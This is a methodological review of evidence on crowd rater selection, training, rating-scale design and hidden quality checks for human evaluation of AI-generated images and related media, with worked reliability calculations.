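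Otani and colleagues posted this task on Amazon Mechanical Turk four times on the same day, changing only who could accept it. One version required more than 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Another also required a location in the US, Canada, the UK, Australia or New Zealand. A stricter one added a skill test of three simple questions. The last version replaced all of these conditions with "Masters" status. Amazon grants this status to raters who have performed well, but Otani and colleagues call the criteria unclear.

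| Entry filter | Alpha, realism | Alpha, prompt match | Median seconds per picture | Realism score, generated | Realism score, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work history | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Work history and location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Work history, location and skill test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Masters | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The raters admitted on work history alone agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance. They gave the generated pictures an average realism score of 3.81, where 4 meant "probably a real photo" with some irregular textures and shapes. They were also the fastest, so paying $0.04 per picture gave the highest hourly pay to the group that did the worst job. At their median speed, these raters earned about $12 an hour, while the Masters earned less than $6.

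Half the pictures were real photographs, so the scores also give some indication of accuracy, which alpha does not measure. The work-history group rated the real photographs 0.97 points higher than the generated ones on average. The gap was 1.60 with the location filter, 1.61 with the skill test as well, and 1.93 for the Masters. The groups that agreed more were therefore also better at telling photographs from generated pictures, though adding the skill test barely changed the gap.

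It is a little odd that filtering by location helped so much with realism, because judging whether a picture looks like a photograph takes hardly any English. Perhaps the filter kept out people who were rushing or using software to submit answers. Otani and colleagues saw many submissions that seemed to come from automated tools. They also warn that raters can easily fake their location with a VPN, and that many US residents don't mainly speak English.

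The skill test raised alpha for prompt match from 0.26 to 0.40 but did not change it for realism. The test had three questions, and candidates passed only if they gave English as their first language and answered the other two correctly. It may have helped only with prompt match because it favours people who can read a caption carefully, which matters much less for judging realism.

Otani and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for these differences and did not report the number of raters in each group, though the limit of 40 pictures per rater means that each group had at least 15. If all 600 ratings in a group were independent, an alpha near 0.4 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.09, and the difference between two such alphas would have one of about ±0.12. The increase from 0.11 to 0.39 is far outside this margin. The skill test's gain of 0.14 on prompt match and the Masters'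 lead of 0.16 over the skill-test group on realism are barely outside it. The true margins are wider, because one careless person could supply 40 of the 600 ratings.

The skill test also shrank the pool so much that collecting the ratings took too long, so Otani and colleagues used the Masters filter for the rest of their work. That work included the DrawBench prompts, on which the raters agreed much less. The entry filter that gave the best agreement in the pilot therefore did not guarantee good agreement on other images.

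### How far a work history can be trusted

Otani and colleagues applied a work-history requirement to every group, so their comparison can't show whether that filter was better than none. Kato, Katsturai and Tajima (2022) included a group without the requirement in *Worker Qualifications for Image-Aesthetic-Assessment Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a small work-in-progress study in which people rated the beauty of photographs. They recruited raters on Mechanical Turk under five sets of conditions and compared the raters' average scores with those in AVA, a collection of photographs with about 210 ratings each.

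| Approval rate | Approved tasks | Correlation with AVA averages | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | No requirement | 0.29 | 1.55 |
| Under 95% | No requirement | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| No requirement | Under 100 | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| Over 95% | Over 100 | 0.32 | 1.06 |
| Over 98% | Over 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Published studies often require 95% approval and 100 tasks, but Kato and colleagues found no significant difference between that requirement and the looser conditions. Only their strictest filter stood out. Otani and colleagues required a slightly stricter work history of every group except Masters, and that requirement alone produced an alpha of about 0.1. A strict history requirement may improve a crowd, but it can't be the only check. An approval rate mostly records that earlier organisers accepted the work, and some of them may never have looked at it closely.

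Organisers still rely on such filters. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) recruited its raters of generated images from Prolific, another crowd platform, and required earlier experience of AI-evaluation tasks. All raters gave the same answer on 80.3% of images. The study had no comparison group without that experience, so the filter's contribution to this figure is unknown. The figure also slightly overstates agreement because it counts images with only one vote as agreement.

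### Nobody has repeated the comparison on newer images

No one appears to have replicated Otani and colleagues' filter comparison on images from 2025 or 2026 models. This is a serious omission because their result depends on how bad the generated pictures were. Much of the Masters' high alpha for realism came from distinguishing photographs from the often visibly defective output of Stable Diffusion. With half the pictures in each class, the Masters' gap of 1.93 points between the classes' mean ratings adds 0.93 to the variance between images, while the work-history group's gap of 0.97 adds only 0.24.

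If a newer model's pictures score only slightly below real photographs, that source of agreement mostly disappears for every group. The 2022 images can't show whether entry tests would then matter more, because only observant raters would notice the remaining defects, or less, because hardly anyone would.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited six professional raters with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, a far stricter filter than any Otani and colleagues tried. They scored images from FLUX.2-dev and two other recent models from 1 to 5 for realism and absence of defects. Their alpha was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.50). On 62% of the images, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points.

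Eldesokey and colleagues' result shows that strict selection isn't enough for good agreement on this question. The same six people agreed far better when the task changed. The result doesn't show that their degrees made no difference, because the study had no less qualified group to compare with. Otani and colleagues got the same 0.39 from a crowd with a location filter, but that crowd's set included real photographs, which raises alpha, and a gap of two points is more likely among six people than among three.

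Other recent panels used entry tests and reported good agreement, or at least careful procedures, but none of them tried omitting the test, so readers can't tell how it affected the scores. Yu and colleagues trained their raters, admitted those who passed a test against reference scores, and got an alpha of 0.72 on five-point scores before adjudication. The professional raters for *Alchemist* (2025), who compared pairs of generated images, also had to pass training and a test.

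### Test questions about visible damage

The evidence for entry tests is stronger for photographs, where organisers can create defects on purpose. Hosu, Lin and Saupe (2018), in *Expertise screening in crowdsourcing image quality*, screened a crowd for people who could recognise technical faults, using test questions built from a database of pristine and artificially distorted images. Requiring 70% accuracy raised the ICC from 0.37 to 0.50. The screened crowd's scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with those of freelance experts, with one restriction on the type of image.

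The correlation of 0.95 is less informative about individual raters than it looks, because averaging over a large crowd cancels out random errors. The rise in ICC is more useful because it concerns single ratings.

By the earlier calculation, that rise is a lot to expect from an entry test. But a test can achieve it without finding exceptionally good raters. Suppose that attentive raters have an ICC of 0.50 and that some of the crowd click at random, with the same average and spread of scores as everyone else. A pair of scores is then informative only if both raters are attentive, so if a share $f$ of the ratings is random, the ICC of the whole crowd is

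$$0.50 \times (1-f)^2$$

With $f$ at 14%, this is 0.37. A test that removed one rater in seven, all of whom clicked at random, would therefore produce the entire improvement. Nobody knows whether this happened in the 2018 experiments, but it would fit the calculation that short tests are good at stopping guessers but poor at separating mediocre candidates from good ones.

Hosu and colleagues later used the same approach to build such questions for *KonIQ-10k*, a large set of rated photographs. They asked 11 freelance photographers, who averaged more than three years' professional experience, to score 240 images. Of these, 29 were pristine, 21 had artificial damage such as blur or altered colours, and 190 were random photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The researchers counted an answer as right if it was within one standard deviation of the photographers' average, after rounding,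 so each question had up to three right answers out of five.

Candidates took a quiz of 20 such questions and needed more than 70% to continue. Of 2,302 people, 1,749 passed and 24% failed. Accepting more than one answer to a question made the quiz easier to pass by guessing. If every question had three right answers, somebody clicking at random would get 60% right on average and have a 13% chance of passing. With two right answers per question, the chance drops to about 0.2%. Organisers who accept several answers to allow for differences of opinion should calculate a random clicker's chance of passing, and make the quiz longer if that chance is too high.

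After the quiz and several later checks, the ICC over the whole collection was 0.46. Hosu and colleagues describe this effect as similar to the one in 2018, but they report no ICC for the *KonIQ-10k* crowd without the checks, so it isn't a second measurement of the improvement. Crowd raters who passed the quiz still tended to mark down photographs with a deliberately blurred background, which the photographers took as an artistic effect.

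Organisers can also set the right answers without experts, using the settings of the software that distorted the images. For *DeepFL-IQA* (2020), raters compared distorted images with the originals, and the test questions used images whose distortion settings made the damage either imperceptible or annoying. This method is cheap, and the reference scores don't depend on anyone's taste, but as with many anchor items, the questions are easy because they come from the two ends of the scale.

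Neither method transfers easily to generated images. An organiser can blur a generated picture, but blur is seldom what is wrong with it. No software setting measures how bad a mistake is when a model draws a hand with six fingers or a shadow falling the wrong way. The organiser therefore has to get the reference scores from people, whose agreement on such pictures may be no better than that of Eldesokey and colleagues' six professionals.

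Raters with professional experience still need a qualification test. The candidates for *UHD-IQA Benchmark Database* (2024), a set of high-resolution photographs, were freelancers with verified expertise in the visual arts. After a training phase, they rated images that included hidden test items, and only 13 of the 25 met the requirements. All 13 scored at least 75% on the test items and had a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the reference scores, measured over 970 test images. With that many items, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, compared with about ±19 for a 20-item quiz. Few organisers can prepare 970 images with reference scores, but the photographers and designers who failed this test might well have passed a short one.

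### An eyesight test that also caught careless raters

A rater who can't see fine detail will miss blur and small distortions however hard they try. Naderi and Cutler (2022), in *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment*, tested whether screening for eyesight improves scores for video. Their test shows rings with a gap, like the letter C, and asks which of eight directions the gap faces. The rater first resizes a picture of a credit card on the screen until it is life-size, so the software can calculate the size of a pixel and draw the rings at the right size. Raters need three correct answers out of five to pass, which someone guessing would get less than 2% of the time.

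In the experiment, raters didn't learn the result of their eyesight test, and those who failed could still rate the clips. Naderi and Cutler then grouped the submissions by eyesight result and compared each group's average scores with those of 24 people who had rated the same clips under controlled conditions in a laboratory. They did this for all submissions, then for only those that had passed every other quality check, such as hidden clips of known quality. The table gives the correlations with the laboratory scores.

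| Submissions | Passed eyesight test | Failed eyesight test |
|---|---|---|
| No other check applied | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Passed all other checks | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Eyesight seems to matter much less than the first row suggests, since most of the difference disappears in the second. This is probably because people who click at random fail the ring test along with the other checks. Used alone, the ring test therefore screens for attention as well as eyesight. Once the other checks have removed careless submissions, any further gain from the ring test comes from screening for eyesight.

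Even the remaining difference is uncertain. Naderi and Cutler report a one-sided p-value of 0.039 for it, and the two-sided value would be about 0.08. The groups also differed in size. Only 13.3% of the submissions that passed the other checks failed on eyesight, so that group's averages rest on far fewer ratings and contain more random error. Naderi and Cutler did not report the number of ratings per clip in each group. If it were 60 and 9, for example, and single ratings had an ICC of 0.5, two groups of equally good raters would produce the published correlations of 0.91 and 0.87. On the same assumptions, group size can't explain the drop to 0.63, because even a single rating per clip would give about 0.65.

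On this evidence, an eyesight test is optional for a panel that already has other checks. But it is quick, and it may matter more for small panels, where one rater with poor eyesight has a larger effect on the average. A colour-vision test can be just as quick. Naderi and Cutler found that two plates from the standard set of 15 were enough to identify colour-blind people with 98% accuracy, but they didn't measure whether excluding those people improves the scores.

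### Selection or learning

An entry test can improve a panel in four ways. It keeps out people who can't do the task and deters those who aren't willing to spend a few minutes on an unpaid or badly paid quiz. It can also teach candidates, if they see the right answers afterwards, and it warns them that somebody is checking. The first two effects change only who joins the panel, while the last two change how people rate.

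Naderi and Cutler's eyesight experiment is the clearest evidence that a test can select better raters rather than train them. Raters got no feedback to learn from, and the organisers excluded nobody until the ratings were in. Those who failed the eyesight test gave worse ratings, at least before the other checks were applied. The Masters in Otani and colleagues' comparison took no entry test, so learning from one can't explain their better agreement.

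The rest of the evidence doesn't separate the effect of selecting good raters from the effect of testing or training them. Raters who had passed Otani and colleagues' skill test spent 20 seconds per picture, compared with 16 for those who hadn't taken it. The test's three simple questions can't have taught them much about judging images, but the extra time could mean either that careful people are more likely to pass or that people become more careful after a test. In *UHD-IQA*, training came before selection, so the 13 successful candidates may have been good from the start or may have learned quickly. *DeepFL-IQA* was designed to have both effects, with a quiz to filter out unqualified raters and more questions hidden in the work to keep the others attentive.

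An organiser could separate the effects by randomly assigning applicants to a test that shows the right answers afterwards, the same test without the answers, or no test, and then having everyone rate the same images, including those who failed. Differences between the three groups would reveal learning or greater care, and comparing those who passed with those who failed in the group tested without answers would reveal selection. None of the image and video experiments described here did this.

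What an organiser should do depends on whether tests mainly select good raters or mainly teach people to rate well. If they mainly select, their benefit depends on how many bad raters apply, so it will be large in an open crowd and small in a carefully chosen team. Naderi and Cutler say their own checks might look redundant with a dedicated group using suitable equipment. Selection also excludes candidates, from 24% of the *KonIQ-10k* crowd to almost half of the *UHD-IQA* professionals. If tests mainly teach, it makes more sense to show everyone the right answers and let those who fail try again with new items. Some failures need only a simple correction. In Naderi and Cutler's pretests, asking people to adjust their screens raised the share of correct answers on a brightness check by 19%, without excluding anyone.

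A quiz on the first day is of little use if the people who do best on it are no better at rating than the others a month later. More evidence on this comes from exam marking than from image rating.

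## Experiments on training raters and redesigning the task

An organiser can try to increase agreement within an existing panel by training the raters or asking them a better question. It is useful to compare the gains with those from checks on the raters themselves. If a clearer question raises agreement as much as an entry test does, it is the better choice because it turns nobody away.

### Written guidance with worked examples

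The most relevant experiment on training used generated video. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024), Zhang, Ma and colleagues had raters compare 2,000 pairs of clips from five models. Both clips in a pair came from the same prompt, and raters picked the better one on each of six criteria. Five volunteers whom the researchers had recruited worked from a one-sentence question per criterion. Five trained volunteers first read a guide that split each criterion into two or three aspects and gave a worked example of each.

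For motion, the question was which clip moved more naturally, smoothly and in line with physical laws. The guide added that a clip should also contain enough movement. Without that, a rater could sensibly prefer a clip in which hardly anything moves, because nothing in it moves wrongly. Alpha rose on every criterion, and most on motion:

| Criterion | Alpha, untrained | Alpha, trained | Untrained raters needed to match five trained |
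|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 9 |
| Consistency over time | 0.178 | 0.288 | 9 |
| Motion | 0.164 | 0.321 | 12 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.145 | 0.236 | 9 |
| Ethics and fairness | 0.055 | 0.107 | 10 |
| Personal preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 8 |

The last column follows from the Spearman-Brown formula. If alpha is $r_1$ without training and $r_2$ with it, the number of untrained raters whose average is as reliable as that of five trained ones is

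$$k = 5 \times \frac{r_2\,(1-r_1)}{r_1\,(1-r_2)}$$

Reading a guide therefore helped about as much as adding three to seven untrained people to the original five, as long as the guide didn't teach everyone the same mistakes.

Agreement was still low after training, with no criterion near the 0.667 that social scientists accept for tentative conclusions, so a trained rater's verdict on a single pair means little. Model rankings are more robust, because each model appeared in 800 pairs and so received 4,000 judgments per criterion from each group. The trained volunteers ranked the five models in the same order as 76 Mechanical Turk Masters on all six criteria. The untrained volunteers matched the Masters' order only on video quality. For prompt match, they ranked Videocrafter2 second, while the other two groups ranked it last.

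Zhang and colleagues also calculated alpha across mixed groups of volunteers and crowd raters. Alpha averaged 0.10 over the six criteria with untrained volunteers and 0.30 with trained ones, compared with 0.32 within the crowd. The crowd had read the same guide as the trained volunteers, so the close match shows that two different groups can learn one standard from it, but not whether that standard is good. The guide even raised agreement about personal preference, perhaps because it told raters to consider the other five criteria as well as their own taste.

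### Whether the raters were the same people

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the trained and untrained volunteers were the same five people. The names "pre-training" and "post-training" suggest they were, but the paper also describes three categories of five raters each, which suggests separate groups. Six of the twelve authors also took part in the rating. One of them had designed the protocol, and so could hardly have counted as untrained.

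If the same people rated before and after training, they had already judged the 2,000 pairs once, and some of the improvement may come from practice. If they were different people, one careless volunteer in the untrained group could explain nearly all of it. When one of five raters clicks at random, both raters are attentive in only six of the ten rater pairs, so alpha drops to 60% of what it would have been. Multiplying the trained column by 0.6 gives 0.20, 0.17, 0.19, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.17, all within 0.03 of the untrained column.

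The rankings count against that explanation, because random votes pull the models' scores together but don't lift the last model to second place. The untrained volunteers also agreed less with the crowd about prompt match (0.07) than with one another (0.145), which suggests that they shared a different idea of what the question meant. Training probably changed how people judged, though the size of the effect is uncertain. A group that rated the clips twice without reading the guide in between would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

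Written guidance can have a much larger effect. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech, which did assign people at random, detailed guidelines produced a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.15 for a short definition. Those guidelines contained criteria that a post either met or didn't. In their guide, Zhang and colleagues told raters what to look at but left them to weigh smooth motion against the amount of motion, and two careful people can weigh these differently.

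### Training compared with bonuses and reputation filters

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert ran a much larger comparison on Mechanical Turk in 2015, which Hutto (2018) describes in detail in *Computing for Social Science*. Raters estimated the number of people in a photograph, scored how positive or negative a tweet was, or found the word that didn't belong in a list. Only the first task involves pictures, and none of them are generated. Every question had five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

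The researchers prepared raters in five ways:

- no preparation
- the usual reputation filter of 95% approval and 100 tasks
- a reading test, with four of five answers correct
- training with examples, followed by a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight
- both the reading test and the training

Each of these was run with and without a bonus that doubled the pay of raters who matched the most common answer. That made ten groups per task, each with 40 raters and 50 items.

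Hutto reports that unprepared raters were right in roughly 55% to 80% of cases on the harder tasks, and screened or trained raters in 65% to 95%. The gains were larger on harder tasks, since nearly everyone could already count people in photographs. The chi-square statistics imply a smaller effect. Dividing chi-square by the number of answers gives the share of the variation in correctness that the ten conditions explain. Over the three tasks, this share is 0.65% when "correct" means matching the crowd's most common answer, about what one would see if half the groups were six or seven percentage points better than the other half. When "correct" means matching an expert or known answer, the share is 0.25%, equivalent to a difference of four or five points.

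The two measures differ most on the photographs, where the conditions explain 1.7% of the variation in whether raters matched the crowd but only 0.2% of the variation in whether they chose the right number of people. So the interventions increased agreement among raters more than they increased accuracy. The bonus probably contributed, because it paid people for agreeing with the majority.

In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, a summary of the experiment for a university seminar, Adam notes from the published chart that raters with only the bonus did worse on all three tasks than raters with no intervention, as did raters who had only passed the reputation filter. Adam also notes that adding bonuses to screening or training brought no significant improvement. Kato and colleagues likewise found that the 95% reputation requirement made no significant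 difference among their photo raters.

The experiment can't show that the training itself taught the raters anything, because the training ended with a test that will have kept out many of the weaker candidates.

A second experiment asked raters to judge the credibility of tweets and compared four procedures:

- a bonus for matching the majority
- a bonus based on the "Bayesian Truth Serum", for which raters also predict what others will answer
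- a bonus for giving an answer that later raters chose as the most plausible
- no bonus, but a second group of raters who picked the best of the earlier answers

Agreement with the crowd was highest under the majority bonus and lowest under the Truth Serum. Agreement with three librarians, who served as the experts, did not differ significantly. Hutto concludes that preparing people works better than changing the process around them. But all four groups had passed the reading test and the training, so this experiment only compares procedures among people who had already done both.

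Hutto's argument about cost is stronger. An organiser trains each rater once, however many items follow, whereas predictions and second opinions add work to every item. For a collection of 10,000 images, even an hour of training per person is a small part of the total cost.

### Labels that say what each score means

A trained rater may still have to guess what a question means. Otani and colleagues tried two wordings of their rating task. Both used the set-up from their filter comparison and the same work-history and location requirements.

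For prompt match, the question was the same in both versions, and only the three middle labels changed:

| Score | General labels | Specific labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not match at all | Does not match at all |
| 2 | Matches just slightly | Has significant discrepancies |
| 3 | Matches somehow | Has several minor discrepancies |
| 4 | Matches almost exactly | Has a few minor discrepancies |
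| 5 | Matches exactly | Matches exactly |

Alpha was 0.07 with the general labels and 0.26 with the specific ones. By the same formula as before, three raters with the specific labels are as reliable as 14 with the general ones, though the 14 is very uncertain because 0.07 is so close to zero. The gain of 0.19 exceeds the margin of about ±0.12 for 600 independent ratings. It is at least as large as the 0.14 that the skill test later added on the same criterion, and new labels, unlike the test, don't shrink the pool of raters.

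Alpha for realism rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but here Otani and colleagues also changed the question. The general version asked raters to score the picture's quality from "Very poor" to "Very good", while the specific version asked whether it looked like an AI-generated photo or a real one. A sharp, attractive picture of a flying castle could deserve a 5 on the first question and a 1 on the second.

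The new question also suited this set of pictures well because half of them were real photographs, so some of the increase comes from asking about something on which the pictures differed more. An organiser who wants to know about quality can't get the same benefit by asking about realism instead. The result for prompt match is a better guide to the effect of labels alone.

Raters can interpret even the specific labels differently. If the prompt asks for two dogs and the picture shows one, some raters will call the missing dog a significant discrepancy and others a minor one. The labels also don't define the boundary between "a few" and "several".

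### Marking defects, checking words and looking things up

Eldesokey and colleagues avoided some of these arguments by changing the form of the raters' answers. Their six professional raters, who had agreed poorly on a five-point score for realism and defects, used every method in the study, so differences between raters can't explain the results. Each comparison used 30 prompts and pictures from three models.

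| What raters judged | How they answered | Alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible defects | Five-point score | 0.39 (0.27 to 0.50) |
| Visible defects | Brush | 0.82 (0.56 to 0.89) |
| Lettering | Yes or no | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.75) |
| Lettering | Graded score | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.86) |
| Lettering | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79 to 0.94) |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | Yes or no, without references | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.68) |
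| Landmarks, styles, named things | Yes or no, with references | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.66) |
| Landmarks, styles, named things | Graded similarity, with references | 0.64 (0.54 to 0.72) |

Raters use a brush to paint over every part of the picture that looks wrong, and the score is the share of pixels they paint. They no longer have to decide whether a good picture with one bad hand should get a 2 or a 4.

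For lettering, raters judge each requested word as right or wrong, and a missing word counts as wrong. They also mark any gap between words, or at either end of the text, where the model has added something. The score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ \text{correct words} - \text{gaps with extra text})}{\text{requested words}}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a sign reading OPEN 24 HOURS and the model draws OPEN 24 24 HOUSR. Two words are right, one is wrong and one gap contains extra text, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Under the yes/no method, this sign fails just as a sign full of gibberish does. A rater who overlooks the swapped letters and the repeated number would pass it.

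Most of the gain on lettering came from replacing the yes/no question with a graded score. Scoring word by word added another 0.08. The intervals for those two methods overlap, but the improvement could still be real. Because the same people used both methods, an interval for the difference would be a better test, but Eldesokey and colleagues don't report one. When they treated every word and gap as a separate item, alpha was 0.96. Developers can also use the word-by-word scores to see which words the model got wrong.

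Raters often didn't know the landmarks, artistic styles and named things, such as characters or products, that they were asked to judge. Without help, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. This fell to 2.5% when software found three reference pictures of the landmark or style and showed them beside the generated image. Without the references, an organiser would need 2.6 times as many raters to collect the same number of usable answers.

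The accompanying rise in alpha, from 0.47 to 0.57, is much less certain because one interval lies entirely inside the other. The two figures also may not be comparable. If the calculation left out the "unsure" responses, the 0.47 covers only cases in which raters thought they knew the subject, while the 0.57 covers nearly all cases.

Fewer "unsure" answers don't necessarily mean more correct ones. If the software finds three photographs of red torii, raters who didn't know what a torii was will confidently reject a stone one and agree with each other. Somebody who knows the subject should choose or at least check the references. Eldesokey and colleagues also found that people without an art background could still struggle to match a style with the examples because they didn't know to look at things like brush strokes and composition.

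### Comparing alphas from different scales

The increase from 0.39 to 0.82 with the brush is the largest gain in the study, and the two intervals don't overlap. It is also the hardest to interpret, because one figure is for scores from 1 to 5 and the other is for areas.

Alpha is the same whether area is measured in pixels or percentages, but the spread of the scores is a problem. A five-point scale limits how far one picture's score can be from the rest, whereas areas can differ a hundredfold, and squaring the differences gives the largest areas enormous weight.

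Suppose two raters mark defects in ten pictures. On nine of them, one rater sees no defect and the other paints 1% of the picture, and each rater is the one who sees nothing about half the time. On the tenth, both paint 20%. The raters disagree about nine of the ten pictures, but alpha is 1 − 0.9/72.5 = 0.99, because the mean squared difference is 0.9 within pictures and 72.5 across all pairs of scores.

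Eldesokey and colleagues' brush data may contain a milder version of this. The interval for their alpha reaches 0.26 below the estimate but only 0.07 above it, as expected if a few badly damaged pictures accounted for much of the agreement. Resampled sets that left those pictures out would have a far lower alpha.

Their second measure, the share of pictures with an extreme disagreement, has a different flaw. A disagreement counts as extreme when two raters differ by at least 40% of the scale, and the share fell from 62% with scores to zero with the brush. With the brush, though, 40% of the scale means 40% of the picture. In a later evaluation of four models, the average defect scores were between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1, which suggests that raters typically painted less than 1% of a picture. Raters who painted so little could hardly have produced an extreme disagreement.

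The painted area also doesn't show where the defect is, so if one rater paints a deformed hand and another paints an equally large smear in the background, their scores match perfectly. Eldesokey and colleagues' overlays of the painted regions do show that raters agreed on the clear defects. Raters disagreed more about how far a defect spread and whether reflections and compression marks counted. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions short to imitate ordinary crowd work, so a fuller guide might well improve agreement.

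A fairer comparison would convert both sets of answers to rank orders before calculating alpha, or sort the painted areas into five groups of equal size. If the brush still had a much higher alpha, the gain would be hard to dispute. It would also help to know the order in which the raters used the methods, since someone who has already scored a picture knows where its defects are. The rating software could also fill in answers suggested by a language model, which would raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment, but the published settings for the word-by-word task have this switched off.

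The size of the study also calls for some caution. Eldesokey and colleagues began with 20 prompts per comparison and stopped at 30, when they say the estimates had settled and the intervals had separated. Adding data until a difference appears makes a chance difference more likely to pass for a real one. This is a minor concern for the brush, where the gap is wide, but a bigger one for the rest of the table, where the intervals of neighbouring methods still overlap.

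Higher agreement about area doesn't necessarily mean that raters agree about what the organiser wants to know. A sixth finger covers very few pixels but ruins a portrait, while a slightly odd texture across the sky covers many and may bother nobody. Raters also can't use the brush to mark something that is missing, such as an arm. They could paint the defects and then choose a severity for each one from a short list, which would keep the precision of the brush and restore the judgment that area leaves out.

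Whether any of this is worth paying for depends on how long it takes, and Eldesokey and colleagues give no times per picture. They found that alpha levelled off at about four raters with the brush but was still unstable at six with five-point scores. If painting takes three times as long as scoring, four painted pictures take as much rater time as twelve scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of twelve scores with a single-rater alpha of 0.39 has a reliability of 0.88, while the average of four painted areas has a reliability of 0.95, if the 0.82 is taken at face value.

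## Experiments on hidden anchor items, trap questions and repeated items

Raters who pass an entry test can still lose attention after hundreds of images, so organisers hide checks among the ordinary items. A few researchers have tested these checks by leaving them out, but they used video clips, speech recordings and photographs of faces rather than generated images.

### How organisers build the checks

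An anchor item needs a reference score that careful raters would not dispute. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, add that anchors should look like ordinary items, that raters should rarely or never see the same anchor twice, and that the right answers should be spread evenly over the possible answers. Le, Edmonds and colleagues tested the effect of this spread on ratings of search results in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*. An even spread gave the best results for both single raters and majority votes, according to a review of their work in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021).

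On a five-point scale, an even spread means that as many anchors deserve a 1 or 2 as deserve a 4 or 5. Organisers can find anchors with a pilot. In *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment*, Ying, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2022) first had raters score 90 clips of video calls, then picked five anchors with widely differing scores. Naderi and Cutler used only clips of excellent or bad quality as anchors in their video tests.

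Anchors in the middle of the scale are harder to use because careful raters differ more there. Suppose an image has a reference score of 3 and a careful rater's random error has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the organiser accepts only a 3, the rater fails about half the time. If the organiser accepts anything from 2 to 4, the rater passes 97% of the time, but someone clicking at random passes 60% of the time. For an excellent image where 4 and 5 are both acceptable, random clicking passes only 40% of the time. Anchors at the ends of the scale are therefore better at catching people who aren't looking, but they don't show whether a rater can tell a 2 from a 3.

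Trap questions are easier to make, because the organiser decides the right answer. Naderi and Cutler added a written message to the middle of an ordinary clip, telling raters which score to select, so raters had to watch that far to see it. The same message could appear across a generated image. Repeated items need no reference score, but the two showings must be far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember the first score.

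Organisers differ on how many checks to insert. Naderi and Cutler put one anchor and one trap in each session with ten ordinary clips, so checks made up a sixth of the items. Le and colleagues used one anchor for every four questions. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing prices, that the number of anchors should be the square root of the number of answers a rater gives. Someone who rates 100 images would see 10 anchors, and someone who rates 2,500 would see 50. This rule suits people who rate many images, but someone who rates only 20 would see four or five anchors, which are too few to judge them by.

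When a rater fails a check, the organiser can discard the session, warn or retrain the rater, or remove them. Naderi and Cutler discarded sessions, so a rater who failed through bad luck lost only ten ratings. Le and colleagues warned raters to reread the instructions if their accuracy was too low, and blocked them from the task if it stayed low. Since good raters occasionally fail an anchor, a gradual response like this makes more sense than immediate removal.

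### Leaving trap clips out of a video test

Naderi and Cutler ran their full video test, then repeated it with new submissions and no trap clips. They aimed for 30 ratings per clip each time and compared the averages with the laboratory scores also used in their eyesight experiment. Without the traps, the correlation with the laboratory scores fell from 0.95 to 0.92, and the share of clips whose average differed significantly from the laboratory score rose from 16% to 29%.

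These figures measure accuracy against the laboratory averages, not inter-rater reliability. Naderi and Cutler report neither an alpha nor an ICC, so the experiment can't show whether traps make raters agree more with one another. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in severity. In the complete test, the crowd's averages were typically 0.72 points away from the laboratory's, or 0.34 points after a linear adjustment for differences in severity and use of the scale.

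The drop from 0.95 to 0.92 may partly be chance. In the same study, Naderi and Cutler ran the test with all its checks on five days, with different raters each day. The correlations with the laboratory were 0.956, 0.964, 0.959, 0.917 and 0.947. The fourth run, which included traps, was about as inaccurate as the later experiment without them. Naderi and Cutler report that the drop is statistically significant, but their significance test doesn't account for this variation between groups of raters. Running each version several times would have let them account for it.

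Some of the remaining differences from the laboratory were also unrelated to careless rating. Half of the 16% came from two heavily compressed versions of the videos. Naderi and Cutler think raters scored these differently because the laboratory used a 40-inch screen and the crowd used laptops and desktop monitors. Trap questions and anchor items would not correct for a difference in screens.

### Bad sessions and the panel's average

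Naderi and Cutler also sorted the sessions from the five runs by which check they had failed, and calculated a separate average for each group:

| Sessions | Ratings per clip | Correlation with laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 104 | 0.96 |
| Failed the screen brightness check | 17 | 0.89 |
| Failed the anchor | 17 | 0.57 |
| Took too long to play the clips | 8 | 0.62 |
| Gave many clips in a row the same score | 6 | 0.29 |

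Only a small part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.57 arises because an average of 17 ratings contains more random error than an average of 104. If single ratings had an ICC of 0.5, raters as good as those who passed the anchor would be expected to reach about 0.94 with 17 ratings. The sessions that failed the brightness check also had 17 ratings per clip and reached 0.89. So a single anchor of obviously excellent or bad quality was good at identifying sessions with poor ratings.

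Discarding those sessions may not have improved the final scores much. They supplied about one rating for every six from sessions that passed. If both groups' averages were about equally spread out, including the discarded sessions would lower the correlation by only about 0.01. Naderi and Cutler's eyesight experiment also suggests a small effect, since the other checks made no difference to the correlation among submissions that had passed the eyesight test.

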